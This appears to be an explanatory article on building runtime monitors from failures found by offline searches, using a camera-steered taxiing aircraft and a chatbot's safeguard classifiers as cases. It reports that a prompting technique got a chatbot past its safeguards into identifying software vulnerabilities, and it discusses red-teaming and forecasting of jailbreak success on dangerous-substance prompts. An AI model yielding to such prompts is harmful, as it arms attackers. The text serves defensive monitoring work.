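# Turning Failures Found Before Release into Runtime Monitors That Stay Valid

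## From finding failures to guarding a running system

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a running AI system and raises an alarm when the system looks likely to fail. Developers can build one from failures that testers found before release. Two cases, one from aviation research and one from a commercial chatbot, show what this requires.

In a flight simulator, a neural network steers a Cessna along a runway using images from a camera on the right wing. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched for situations in which the network fails, and found that some involve brightly lit runway markings. In the morning, the network can mistake a strip at the side of the runway for the centreline and steer the aircraft towards it and off the runway. At night, from the same starting position, the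 strip is too dark to mislead it. To prevent this failure in use, a monitor must recognise the dangerous view from the camera image while there is still runway left, and a fallback controller must then take over the steering or slow the aircraft down.

The chatbot is Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. Here a monitor has to act between the user's request and the model's answer. It has to work on wordings the Amazon researchers never tried, without interfering with the ordinary debugging requests of many programmers, which look much the same.

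Safeguards now affect whether a model is released to the public. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

### The parts and their names

An *offline failure search* is any systematic attempt, before release, to find inputs or situations in which a system fails. Engineers of aircraft and cars usually call this falsification or stress testing, while people who work on language models call it red teaming. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three aims: finding one disturbance in the environment that makes the system violate a safety property, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure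 is. The Fable 5 case fits "before release" only loosely, since the model was already public when the Amazon report reached the US government. But Anthropic then suspended access and built its new safeguard before the relaunch on 1 July.

The search produces a *failure map*, a record or model of where the system fails. It can be a set of labelled examples, a region, a rule or a trained predictor. For the aircraft, it is the region of all positions and headings from which the controller will run the aircraft off the runway, given the time of day and the clouds. For a chatbot, it may be just a collection of labelled prompts.

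A *monitor* scores or flags the running system's inputs, internal states or outputs. Some monitors produce a *trust score*, a numerical estimate of how likely the system is to be right or safe on a particular input or output. If a flag triggers an action, such as blocking a reply or calling in a person, the monitor is a *guard*. The *fallback* is the safer behaviour that takes over. Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks for the aircraft. One steered it by GPS, and the other slowed it a little with every flagged image, to a stop if necessary. When Fable 5's classifier fires, the request goes to its fallback, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

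A guard that hands requests to a fallback model can be no better than that model. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore protects mainly against requests that only Fable 5, the stronger model, could fulfil.

### Guarding a failure and repairing it

A guard limits the effects of a fault without fixing it. The camera network still mistakes the side strip for the centreline, but the guard keeps that mistake from steering the aircraft. Fixing the fault means changing the system itself, usually by retraining it on the failures found in the search. Developers often do both. Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained the taxiing network on images of its failures. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests and also runs classifiers around them.

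Retraining requires access to the model and to data resembling its original training set, and it can worsen performance in cases the model used to handle well. The retrained taxiing network, for example, did worse than the old one from some starting positions. A guard can be added to a model that nobody can retrain, but every false alarm burdens the user. A failure map describes the system as it was during the search, so if developers later retrain the system, a guard built from the map may no longer match where the failures occur.

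### Notation and a table of counts

The system *f* takes an input *x*, which may be a camera image, a prompt or a whole conversation. The failure label *y* is 1 if *f* fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. The monitor computes a score *s(x)*, which is higher for inputs that look more dangerous, and raises an alarm whenever *s(x)* is at or above a threshold *T*. A trust score is higher for inputs that look safer, so one minus the trust score can serve as *s*. A guarded system returns *f(x)* when *s(x)* < *T* and the fallback's output otherwise.

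Suppose that testers run 10,000 cases and that *f* fails on 100 of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm: *s(x)* ≥ *T* | No alarm: *s(x)* < *T* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure (*y* = 1) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless case (*y* = 0) | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

*Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real failures that set off an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *miss rate* is the share that do not, 10%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. False alarms still outnumber true ones, 99 to 90, because harmless cases are so much more common than failures.

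A monitor's *operating point* is its false-positive rate and recall at a given threshold, here 1% and 90%. Lowering *T* might move the same monitor to 5% and 97%. Anthropic made a similar choice for Fable 5, deliberately setting its classifiers to fire on many requests that were probably harmless. These false positives could include very basic questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking the model "What is protein?" got the writer switched to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer days later.

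*AUROC*, a summary figure common in research papers, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs of one failure and one harmless case. In 90 × 9,801 = 882,090 of these pairs, only the failure set off an alarm, so the failure scored higher. In 10 × 99 = 990 pairs, only the harmless case set off an alarm, so the failure scored lower. In the rest, both cases lie on the same side of *T*, and the counts do not show which scored higher. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.891 to 0.999. Conversely, an AUROC of 0.95 does not determine how many failures a monitor catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is what its operator needs to know.

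*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports one operating point. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation and answers in a few words, including a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The label *y* here is the stronger classifier's verdict, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier and does not account for harm that both miss.

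Labels are even harder to get once a guard is running. If an alarm slows the aircraft and it stays on the runway, nobody sees what would have happened without the alarm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that an alarm is not false merely because the intervention that followed prevented a failure. Counting false alarms requires labels from an independent source. A simulator can supply them by running the same situation again with the guard switched off.

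### What "valid" means, and what can end it

Here, a monitor is *valid* as long as the operating point measured before release still holds in use. A valid monitor can still be mediocre. If its measured recall was 60% and it catches 60% of failures in use, its operator can plan around that. A monitor that scored 99% in the laboratory but catches 80% in use is invalid, and more dangerous, because someone may have approved the release based on the 99% figure.

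Recall is P(*s(x)* ≥ *T* | *y* = 1), and the false-positive rate is P(*s(x)* ≥ *T* | *y* = 0). Both depend on which inputs *x* arrive and how often, and on *y*, which follows from what *f* does and the rule for what counts as failing. Even with the monitor and its threshold held fixed, the operating point can therefore shift if the inputs, *f*, or the failure rule changes.

**The inputs change.** The inputs a monitor meets in use can differ from those it was built on, which is usually called *distribution shift*. Chakraborty and colleagues attach a recall guarantee to their failure detector, but they do not expect it to hold exactly on runways missing from the data used to set the threshold. With chatbots, some users also change their inputs on purpose to get past the monitor. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but this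 figure measures recall on one known technique and does not guarantee similar recall on new ones.

**The system changes.** Developers retrain models, adapt them to new tasks and compress them to cut computing costs. Any of these updates can change which inputs the model fails on. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call the set of inputs a model handles correctly its "model scope", and stress that two different models have different scopes. An update can also change the monitor's scores if the monitor uses the model's internals. The standard example is an *activation probe*, a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan found that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) often degrades a probe left unchanged, while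 storing the model's numbers at lower precision rarely does.

**The definition of failure changes.** Dario and colleagues tested a network that draws a box around the runway in images taken during landing. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is high enough. Most applications accept 0.5, but they required 0.7 because the task is safety-critical. A stricter threshold can turn successes into failures even when the images and the network stay the same.

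For language models, the definition is a written policy, and companies revise it. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), two months later the company had rewritten the rules to allow benign uses, produced new training data from the new rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic gives no such figure for recall and says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

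Anthropic had to retrain because a conventional classifier learns a policy indirectly, from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a new policy therefore requires new examples. It introduces models that are given the policy as input with each case, so developers can revise it without retraining. These models are slower, though, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform them.

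A monitor is *stale* when, for any of these reasons, its measured performance no longer holds. *Revalidation* means measuring the monitor's performance again, at its threshold, after something has changed.

### Why search and monitoring need each other

A search for failures can run for hours and use information that no system has in operation. The search for the taxiing aircraft took about 15 hours and used roughly a million sampled situations, with the simulator supplying the aircraft's true position and heading for each. In operation, the system has only a camera image and a fraction of a second to process it. It runs 25 times per second with its guard and fallback, compared with 33 without them.

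A moving aircraft cannot use the failure map directly, because the map is organised by true position and heading, and the network's estimates of these are what go wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore used the map to label images as safe or dangerous, and trained a classifier to recognise the dangerous ones from the image alone. The search was still necessary because it provided the training labels.

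Speed and visibility limit every monitor. *Lead time*, the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of, shrinks when a monitor computes slowly or uses old observations. A monitor also cannot flag what it does not observe. In an example from *Physical AI*, a monitor that checks only sensors and system health may raise no alarm when a robot grasps the wrong cup. OpenAI addresses the speed problem in domains such as biology by using small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content for a slower reasoning model to review. Sometimes this review runs alongside the conversation, so the user does not have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power.

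The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification and runtime monitoring within one framework. Information from use can also inform testing, because a monitor encounters situations that the designers of a falsification search did not think to include. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and that the company has used it to improve its other classifiers.

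## How offline searches find failures and what they miss

The simplest search runs the system on inputs drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in use, and counts the failures. For a system that rarely fails, this takes a great many runs. Moss (2021) notes in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* that a random search may even estimate the probability of a rare failure as zero. Testers therefore steer the search towards failures, and how they steer it affects the resulting failure map.

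| Method | What testers supply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, and a model of how likely each disturbance is | Likely sequences of disturbances that end in failure |
| Surrogate-assisted testing | A simulator, and a score for how clearly each test passes or fails | Labelled tests, and if-then rules for when the system fails |
| Bayesian safety validation | A simulator, and a model of how often each operating condition occurs | A failure probability for every condition, and an overall failure rate |
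| Red teaming | A language model, and people or another model to write prompts | Prompts that produced a forbidden response |

Reachability analysis instead computes all the starting states that lead to failure. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) does this for the taxiing aircraft.

### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any collision-avoidance system fails if another vehicle swerves hard enough at the last moment, so the mere existence of a failure tells testers little. They want the failures that are most likely to happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for these in a simulator that advances in steps. At step *t* the simulated world is in state *zₜ*, and a disturbance *dₜ* occurs, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's manoeuvre. A model of the environment gives its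 probability density, p(*dₜ* | *zₜ*). The search then has to

maximise log p(*d₁* | *z₁*) + log p(*d₂* | *z₂*) + … + log p(*dₙ* | *zₙ*),

subject to the run ending in a failure.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the solution is the likeliest sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.

*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) includes a toy landing problem that illustrates this objective. An aircraft approaches a runway in ten steps. At each step a gust pushes it sideways by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the landing fails if the aircraft ends up more than 1 unit from the centreline. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, a single gust of 1 unit would take it to that limit. That gust would contribute −1²/(2 × 0.03²), or about −556,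 to the sum. Ten gusts of 0.1 in the same direction would move the aircraft just as far but contribute about −5.6 each, or −56 in total, and the constant terms are the same in both cases. The most likely failure is therefore a steady push to one side.

To find such sequences automatically, Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward for each disturbance is its log-probability. Ending in failure adds a bonus, and ending safely subtracts the run's distance from failure. The bonus has to be large. In the landing problem, a run without gusts scores −1, from its miss distance, while the likeliest failure scores −56 before the bonus, so with a bonus of 10 the program would learn to apply no gusts.

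Their learning method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbances it has tried. For the landing problem, it would go roughly like this:

1. The first runs use random gusts throughout. The search stores each opening gust with the average reward of the runs that began with it.
2. On a later run, it picks the opening gust with the highest average reward plus a bonus for gusts it has rarely tried. Now and then it adds a new opening gust instead.
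3. It continues in this way down the tree until it reaches a state it has not stored. It adds that state and finishes the run with random gusts.
4. It updates the averages along the path and starts again. At the end it returns the best complete run it has seen.

The search does not require access to the system's internal state. Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, which they received as compiled software whose internal state they could not see. They controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, and returned to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that had led to it.

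A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search used 2,000 runs for each of 100 starting encounters between two aircraft and found failures in 18 of those encounters. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to an alert, so one of them began its climb from below the other. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these involved a coordination flaw that the developers already knew about, in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and none got out of the way.

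*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search at finding failures in driving simulations, and that the failures it found were more likely to occur.

### Surrogates, rules and failure surfaces

Some systems are too slow to test thousands of times. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, tested a network-traffic system that takes about four and a half minutes per test. They replaced many of the tests with predictions from a *surrogate*, a fast model trained on the tests already run.

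Each test gets a score, which is negative if the system fails and further from zero when the result is clearer. Suppose the surrogate's typical error is 2. If it predicts a score of 8 for a new test, the true score probably lies between 6 and 10, so the method records a pass without running the system. If it predicts −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both outcomes, so the method runs the real test and retrains the surrogate on the result. Jodat and colleagues trained seven types of surrogate and always used the one with the lowest current error. In experiments on 12 requirements that were quick to test, they could check every label, and about 1.4% were wrong.

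A standard algorithm then uses the labelled tests to learn if-then rules for when the system fails. Across 16 requirements, the rules classified 83% of randomly generated tests correctly, compared with 72% for rules learned from random testing. They predicted 88% of the failures, and 72% of the tests they predicted to fail did fail. If these rules were used as a monitor, 28% of their alarms would therefore be false, and that share would be larger wherever failures are rarer than in the random tests.

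Jodat and colleagues wanted the rules mainly to identify *spurious* failures, which occur because the test is unreasonable. One rule predicts that an autopilot will fail to reach the desired altitude if, for the first 300 seconds, the pilot keeps the nose pointing steeply down and the throttle almost closed. The rule alone isn't enough to tell whether the autopilot is at fault, so the researchers checked the aircraft's handbook. It tells pilots to open the throttle and not to point the nose down when they want to climb, so the researchers concluded that the failure was spurious. Although such a failure doesn't help with debugging the autopilot, they suggest using the rule as a safeguard against pilot error.

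*Bayesian safety validation* fits a surface that gives a probability of failure for every operating condition. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a neural network that detects runways during landing. The researchers varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and counted each missed runway as a failure.

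The surface is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from nearby tested ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In each round, the method tests three new points: one where the surface is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. The first two choices favour common conditions at first and rare ones later, while the third always favours common conditions. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, choosing only boundary points gave an estimated failure rate that was off by 94%, because the search stayed with the first region it found. Using all three choices reduced the error to under 4%.

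The runway detector failed on 571 of the 999 images tested, or 57.2%. To estimate the failure rate in use, Moss and colleagues laid a fine grid over the surface, weighted each point by how often its conditions should occur, and added up the weights of the points where the surface predicts failure. This gave an estimate of 0.58%. At that rate, random testing of 999 images would have found only about six failures. But the estimate depends heavily on the weights. For example, the researchers assumed that approach angles cluster around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and they recommend learning such figures from flight data. The method also becomes harder to apply as the number of conditions grows, and this example had only two.

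Surrogates can also pick tests from a large fixed dataset. In the 2021 thesis, Moss trained a classifier on the failures found so far and used it to choose which items to test next. Such a classifier is close to a monitor because it scores how dangerous an input is before anyone knows the outcome.

### Red teaming and forecasting

Language models have no short list of operating conditions to vary. Human red teamers write prompts, read the responses, revise the prompts that almost caused a failure and keep the ones that did. In automated red teaming, another language model writes the prompts, and a program or a further model judges the responses. This produces far more prompts than human red teaming, but usually far fewer than a popular model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts,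 while deployed models answer billions a day.

Jones and colleagues try to close this gap by extrapolation. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produces no harmful answer in one attempt may produce one in one of 10,000 attempts. They call the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer in a single attempt its *elicitation probability*, here written *e*. Even unsuccessful prompts are informative by this measure, because a prompt with *e* = 0.001 is closer to success than one with *e* = 0.000001.

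The forecast predicts the highest elicitation probability, *e*, among *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each *e* to a score, −log(−log *e*), and find that for the most dangerous prompts this score rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Suppose that the most dangerous 1% of test prompts have an *e* of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Moving from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third. The most dangerous prompt should then have an *e* of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, among 100,000.

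Rare failures also become likely over many prompts. If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low can make a release look safer than it is.

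Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because that takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled hundreds of answers per prompt and checked them for keywords. Here the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The forecasts extrapolate to at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set contains, and they are untested at billions of prompts. They also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but real attackers change their prompts in response to the model. Because a forecast is a number, a developer can learn from it that a model needs a monitor, but not what the monitor should look for, and gets no new prompts to train it on.

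### Why a failure map is not a sample of use

A steered search finds failures far more often than they occur in use, about a hundred times as often in the runway study. A monitor trained on images from the search will overestimate the danger of ordinary images unless its developers correct its scores for how rare failures are in use.

Many of the failures these searches find are variants of one failure. Lipkis and Agogino explain that adaptive stress testing rewards only likelihood, so with enough training its best results all become minor variations of the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 starting encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not, keeping the ten best runs from each. The 28 failures they found came from only 10 of these encounters. If a developer splits such failures at random into training and test data, near-copies end up in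 both, and the monitor's measured recall will be too high.

When a search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have been too weak. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this about the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no failure. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, tree search found more failures the longer it ran, while random sampling found none. However, random sampling that finds no failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate, which a steered search cannot. If 1,000 independent random draws from the conditions of use produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

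Testers can sometimes undo the distortion by *importance weighting*. Let *p(x)* be the probability of input *x* in use and *q(x)* the probability that the search tests it. As before, *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. From *n* tests, the failure rate in use is approximately

(1/*n*) × the sum over all tests of *yᵢ* × *p(xᵢ)* / *q(xᵢ)*.

Each failure gets less weight if the search sampled its conditions more often than they occur in use, and more weight if it sampled them less often. The formula works only if *q* is above zero wherever a failure can occur in use, because weighting can't account for failures that the search had no chance of finding.

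Suppose a camera system encounters low sun in 1% of cases in use, but testers devote 800 of 1,000 tests to it. The system fails 400 of these tests and 2 of the 200 in ordinary light, for a raw failure rate of 40.2%. Each failure's weight is its lighting condition's share of use divided by that condition's share of tests, which is 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 for low sun and 0.99/0.2 = 4.95 for ordinary light. The estimated failure rate in use is therefore (400 × 0.0125 + 2 × 4.95)/1,000, or about 1.5%.

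The same weights can also change a monitor's measured recall. If a monitor catches all 400 low-sun failures but neither of the two ordinary ones, its recall on the failure map is 99.5%. In use, low-sun failures account for only 5 of every 14.9 failures, so its recall there is about 34%. This estimate is shaky because it relies on only two ordinary failures with very large weights.

Tree search adapts as it runs, which makes its *q* hard to write down. Lipkis and Agogino get around this by sampling a second time. In the landing problem, they first trained a program to choose the gusts most likely to cause a failure. They then simulated ten million new landings. At each step, the gust was an ordinary one with 5% probability and otherwise an ordinary one shifted by the program's choice, so the probability of every sequence was known. They estimated a failure rate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, compared with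 an exact value of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary random sampling would need more than a trillion landings, on average, to produce one failure. However, the standard error was large, at 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, and Lipkis and Agogino warn that a program that is not fully trained consistently produces estimates that are too low.

Nobody can calculate *q*, the probability that a human red teamer writes a given prompt, because red teamers follow hunches, borrow tricks from colleagues and try variations of whatever has already worked. That probability may be zero for prompts in languages or on subjects that nobody on the team knows. In automated red teaming, developers can compute *q* if a language model writes each prompt independently. They still don't know *p*, the probability that a user will send that prompt, and attackers change *p* deliberately. Developers can still train a monitor on the failures that red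 teaming finds, but the share of those failures that it catches is not an estimate of its recall in use.

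## A complete example: an aircraft that taxis by camera

The taxiing study that Chakraborty and colleagues published in October 2024 covers the whole process for one system: a search, a monitor, an alarm threshold, tests on unfamiliar runways, a fallback and a repair. The task is still a common benchmark, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses it to test how closely a learned model can imitate the camera's view.

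### Computing where the aircraft will fail

The aircraft rolls at a constant 5 metres per second. Its state *z* consists of its distance *p* from the centreline, its position along the runway, and its heading *θ* relative to the centreline. A neural network estimates *p* and *θ* from each image, and a formula converts the estimates into a rate of turn:

turn rate = tan(−0.74 × estimated *p* − 0.44 × estimated *θ*).

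At Grant County International Airport in Washington State, one of five airports in the study, the aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. Let *l(z)* = 10 − |*p*|, the number of metres left before failure. The *value function* is the smallest value that *l* takes over the next *t* seconds:

V(*z*, *t*) = minimum of *l(z(τ))* over all times *τ* from 0 to *t*,

where *z(τ)* is the aircraft's state *τ* seconds after it starts from *z* with the network steering. If the aircraft drifts from 7 metres out to 9 and then returns, V is 1. If it drifts out to 10.5 metres, V is −0.5, even if it comes back. The failure set contains every starting state for which V is zero or less. Engineers call it the backward reachable tube.

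Simulating a full run from each of a million starting states would take about 70 days, at six seconds per run. Reachability analysis saves most of this time by working backwards. With no time left, V is simply *l(z)*. For longer times,

V(*z*, *t*) = the smaller of *l(z)* and V(*z′*, *t* − *δ*),

where *z′* is the state that the aircraft reaches a short time *δ* later. To find *z′*, the search needs only one image per state. The simulator renders the image, the network estimates *p* and *θ*, the formula gives the turn, and the equations of motion give the next state. The value already computed for *z′* covers the rest of the run.

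Chakraborty and Bansal had stored V on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states. The 2024 study added two dimensions, time of day and cloud cover, and each added dimension multiplies the number of grid points. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate V, penalising it wherever its output violated the continuous-time version of the rule above. They trained a separate network for each runway because training one for all five proved unstable. The resulting map is approximate, and there is no proof that every state outside the failure set is safe. The map also covers only the next 10 seconds, so a "safe" state is one from which the aircraft stays on the runway for at least that long.

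In all conditions, the aircraft left the runway if it started too close to the edge, especially if it was facing outwards. Better vision would not prevent all of these failures, because the failure set shrank but did not disappear when Chakraborty and Bansal replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading. Clouds and the aircraft's evening shadow made little difference. Darkness removed some failures, including the one with the bright side strip, but added others in which the network could no longer detect the centreline.

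### Labelling images by what happens to the aircraft

An easier way to label images for training a monitor is to compare the network's estimates with the true position and heading, and call an image dangerous if the error exceeds a limit. Chakraborty and colleagues show two runs for which this gives the wrong label. In one, the network's initial error was above the limit, but the aircraft stayed on the runway, probably because the steering corrected for it. In the other, the initial error was below the limit, but the aircraft ended up off the runway. A monitor trained on these labels would tend to raise a false alarm in the first case and miss the failure in the second. Changing the limit did not solve the problem.

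How much an error matters depends on where the aircraft is, which way it is heading and what the camera will see next. The value function accounts for all three. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* applies similar reasoning to driving, using a network that evaluates the safety of a whole planned manoeuvre.

Disagreement between networks was no better at identifying dangerous states. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of the camera network from different random starting weights and marked a state as dangerous if their estimates differed widely. All five gave similar wrong estimates with high confidence in some failure states, and their estimates differed in some harmless states near the middle of the map. The study supports these comparisons with maps of the labels. It does not report results for a monitor trained on error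 labels, so it does not show how much recall such a monitor would lose.

Perception error is still useful if testers calculate how it affects the aircraft. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured the camera network's errors on test images and computed the failure set for the worst combination of errors within a given bound. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the network's errors remain within bounds that cover 99.68% of those observed. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the proof failed for the original steering formula but succeeded for versions with different coefficients. The original formula reacts much less to the estimated distance from the centreline than the one in the 2024 study, so the result does not carry over to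 that formula. The method is also designed for certifying a controller before use, not for monitoring it in operation.

### Building the monitor

To train a monitor that uses only the camera image, Chakraborty and colleagues sampled states at random, rendered the image for each, and automatically labelled it a failure if the state lay in the failure set. The 240,000 training images covered all 12 combinations of three runways (Grant County, Atlanta and Eielson in Alaska), two times of day (morning and night) and two sky conditions (clear and overcast). For the monitor, they took a standard image classifier already trained on other pictures and trained it further on these images for about an hour and a half.

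The classifier learned patterns that the researchers had found by studying failures one at a time. It flagged views from close to the runway's edge and views of misleading markings. On some runways it flagged a view by day but not a similar one at night, when lights along the centreline help the camera network locate the aircraft. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary of the failure set, where almost identical images can have opposite labels.

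*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) avoids the need for an image classifier by computing the failure set over a vehicle's estimated state and the uncertainty of that estimate. Both are available in operation, so the vehicle can check directly whether it is in the failure set. In simulations of other vehicles, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the safety system treated the estimate as exact. But the method needs an estimator that reports high uncertainty when its estimates are unreliable. The five camera networks would not have met this requirement, because they agreed with each other on wrong answers.

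### Setting a threshold with a recall guarantee

The monitor's score *s(x)* is the probability of failure that the classifier assigns to image *x*. A threshold of 0.5 would be the usual choice. Chakraborty and colleagues instead wanted a recall of at least 99.5%, and set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use held-out examples to guarantee an error rate. These examples form the *calibration set*. Since recall concerns only failures, they used the class-conditional version of the method, in which the calibration set contains only failures:

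1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, *α*. For a recall of 99.5%, *α* = 0.005.
2. Score *n* images of failures that the classifier did not see in training, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply *α* by *n* + 1 and round down to get a whole number *k*.
4. Set the threshold *T* to the *k*-th lowest score.

The proof that this works rests on an assumption called *exchangeability*. Suppose a new failure arrives, making *n* + 1 failures in total. They are exchangeable if swapping any of them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. The new failure's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. The monitor misses it only if its score is below the *k*-th lowest calibration score, which would put it among the *k* lowest of all *n* + 1. The chance of this is *k*/(*n* + 1), which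 is at most *α*, and tied scores can only reduce it. Therefore

P(*s(x)* ≥ *T* | *y* = 1) ≥ 1 − *α*.

The left-hand side is the definition of recall. Chakraborty and colleagues take the ranking argument from earlier work and add this last step, which turns a general guarantee for one class into a guarantee on a monitor's recall.

With 999 calibration failures and *α* = 0.005, *k* is 5. A new failure goes unnoticed only if it ranks among the five lowest of 1,000, which has a 0.5% probability. With fewer than 199 calibration failures, *k* is zero, and the monitor can keep the guarantee only by flagging every image. Chakraborty and colleagues used 40,000 calibration images, which makes *T* the 200th lowest score. That score was 0.019, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever the classifier's estimated probability of failure is 1.9% or more. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the same images would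 have supported a guarantee of only 98.25%.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A monitor that assigns scores at random could also meet it by flagging about 99.5% of all images. The guarantee also applies only to single images from randomly sampled states. A real aircraft spends much of its time in a small part of the map and sees long series of similar images, so a monitor that misses one image may well miss the next. The share of dangerous runs in which the monitor raises an alarm in time could therefore be higher or lower than 99.5%.

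Other aviation researchers also use conformal prediction. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines it with a prediction model and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which judges a case by the most similar known cases, to warn test pilots of danger in advance.

### Testing the monitor on new runways

The calibration images came from the same kinds of conditions as the training images. For the test, Chakraborty and colleagues changed the time of day to evening and added two runways new to the monitor, at Newark and San Francisco. They also recalibrated the monitor by adding images from the test conditions to the calibration set. The table gives percentages for clear skies first, then overcast skies. Accuracy is the share of all images, safe and dangerous, that the monitor classified correctly.

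| Runway | In training data? | Recall | Recall, recalibrated | Accuracy | Accuracy, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5 / 98.3 | 99.7 / 98.5 | 90.5 / 94.8 | 87.3 / 93.5 |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 94.3 / 97.9 | 92.4 / 97.2 |
| Eielson | Yes | 99.2 / 98.7 | 99.5 / 99.1 | 98.8 / 98.9 | 98.5 / 98.7 |
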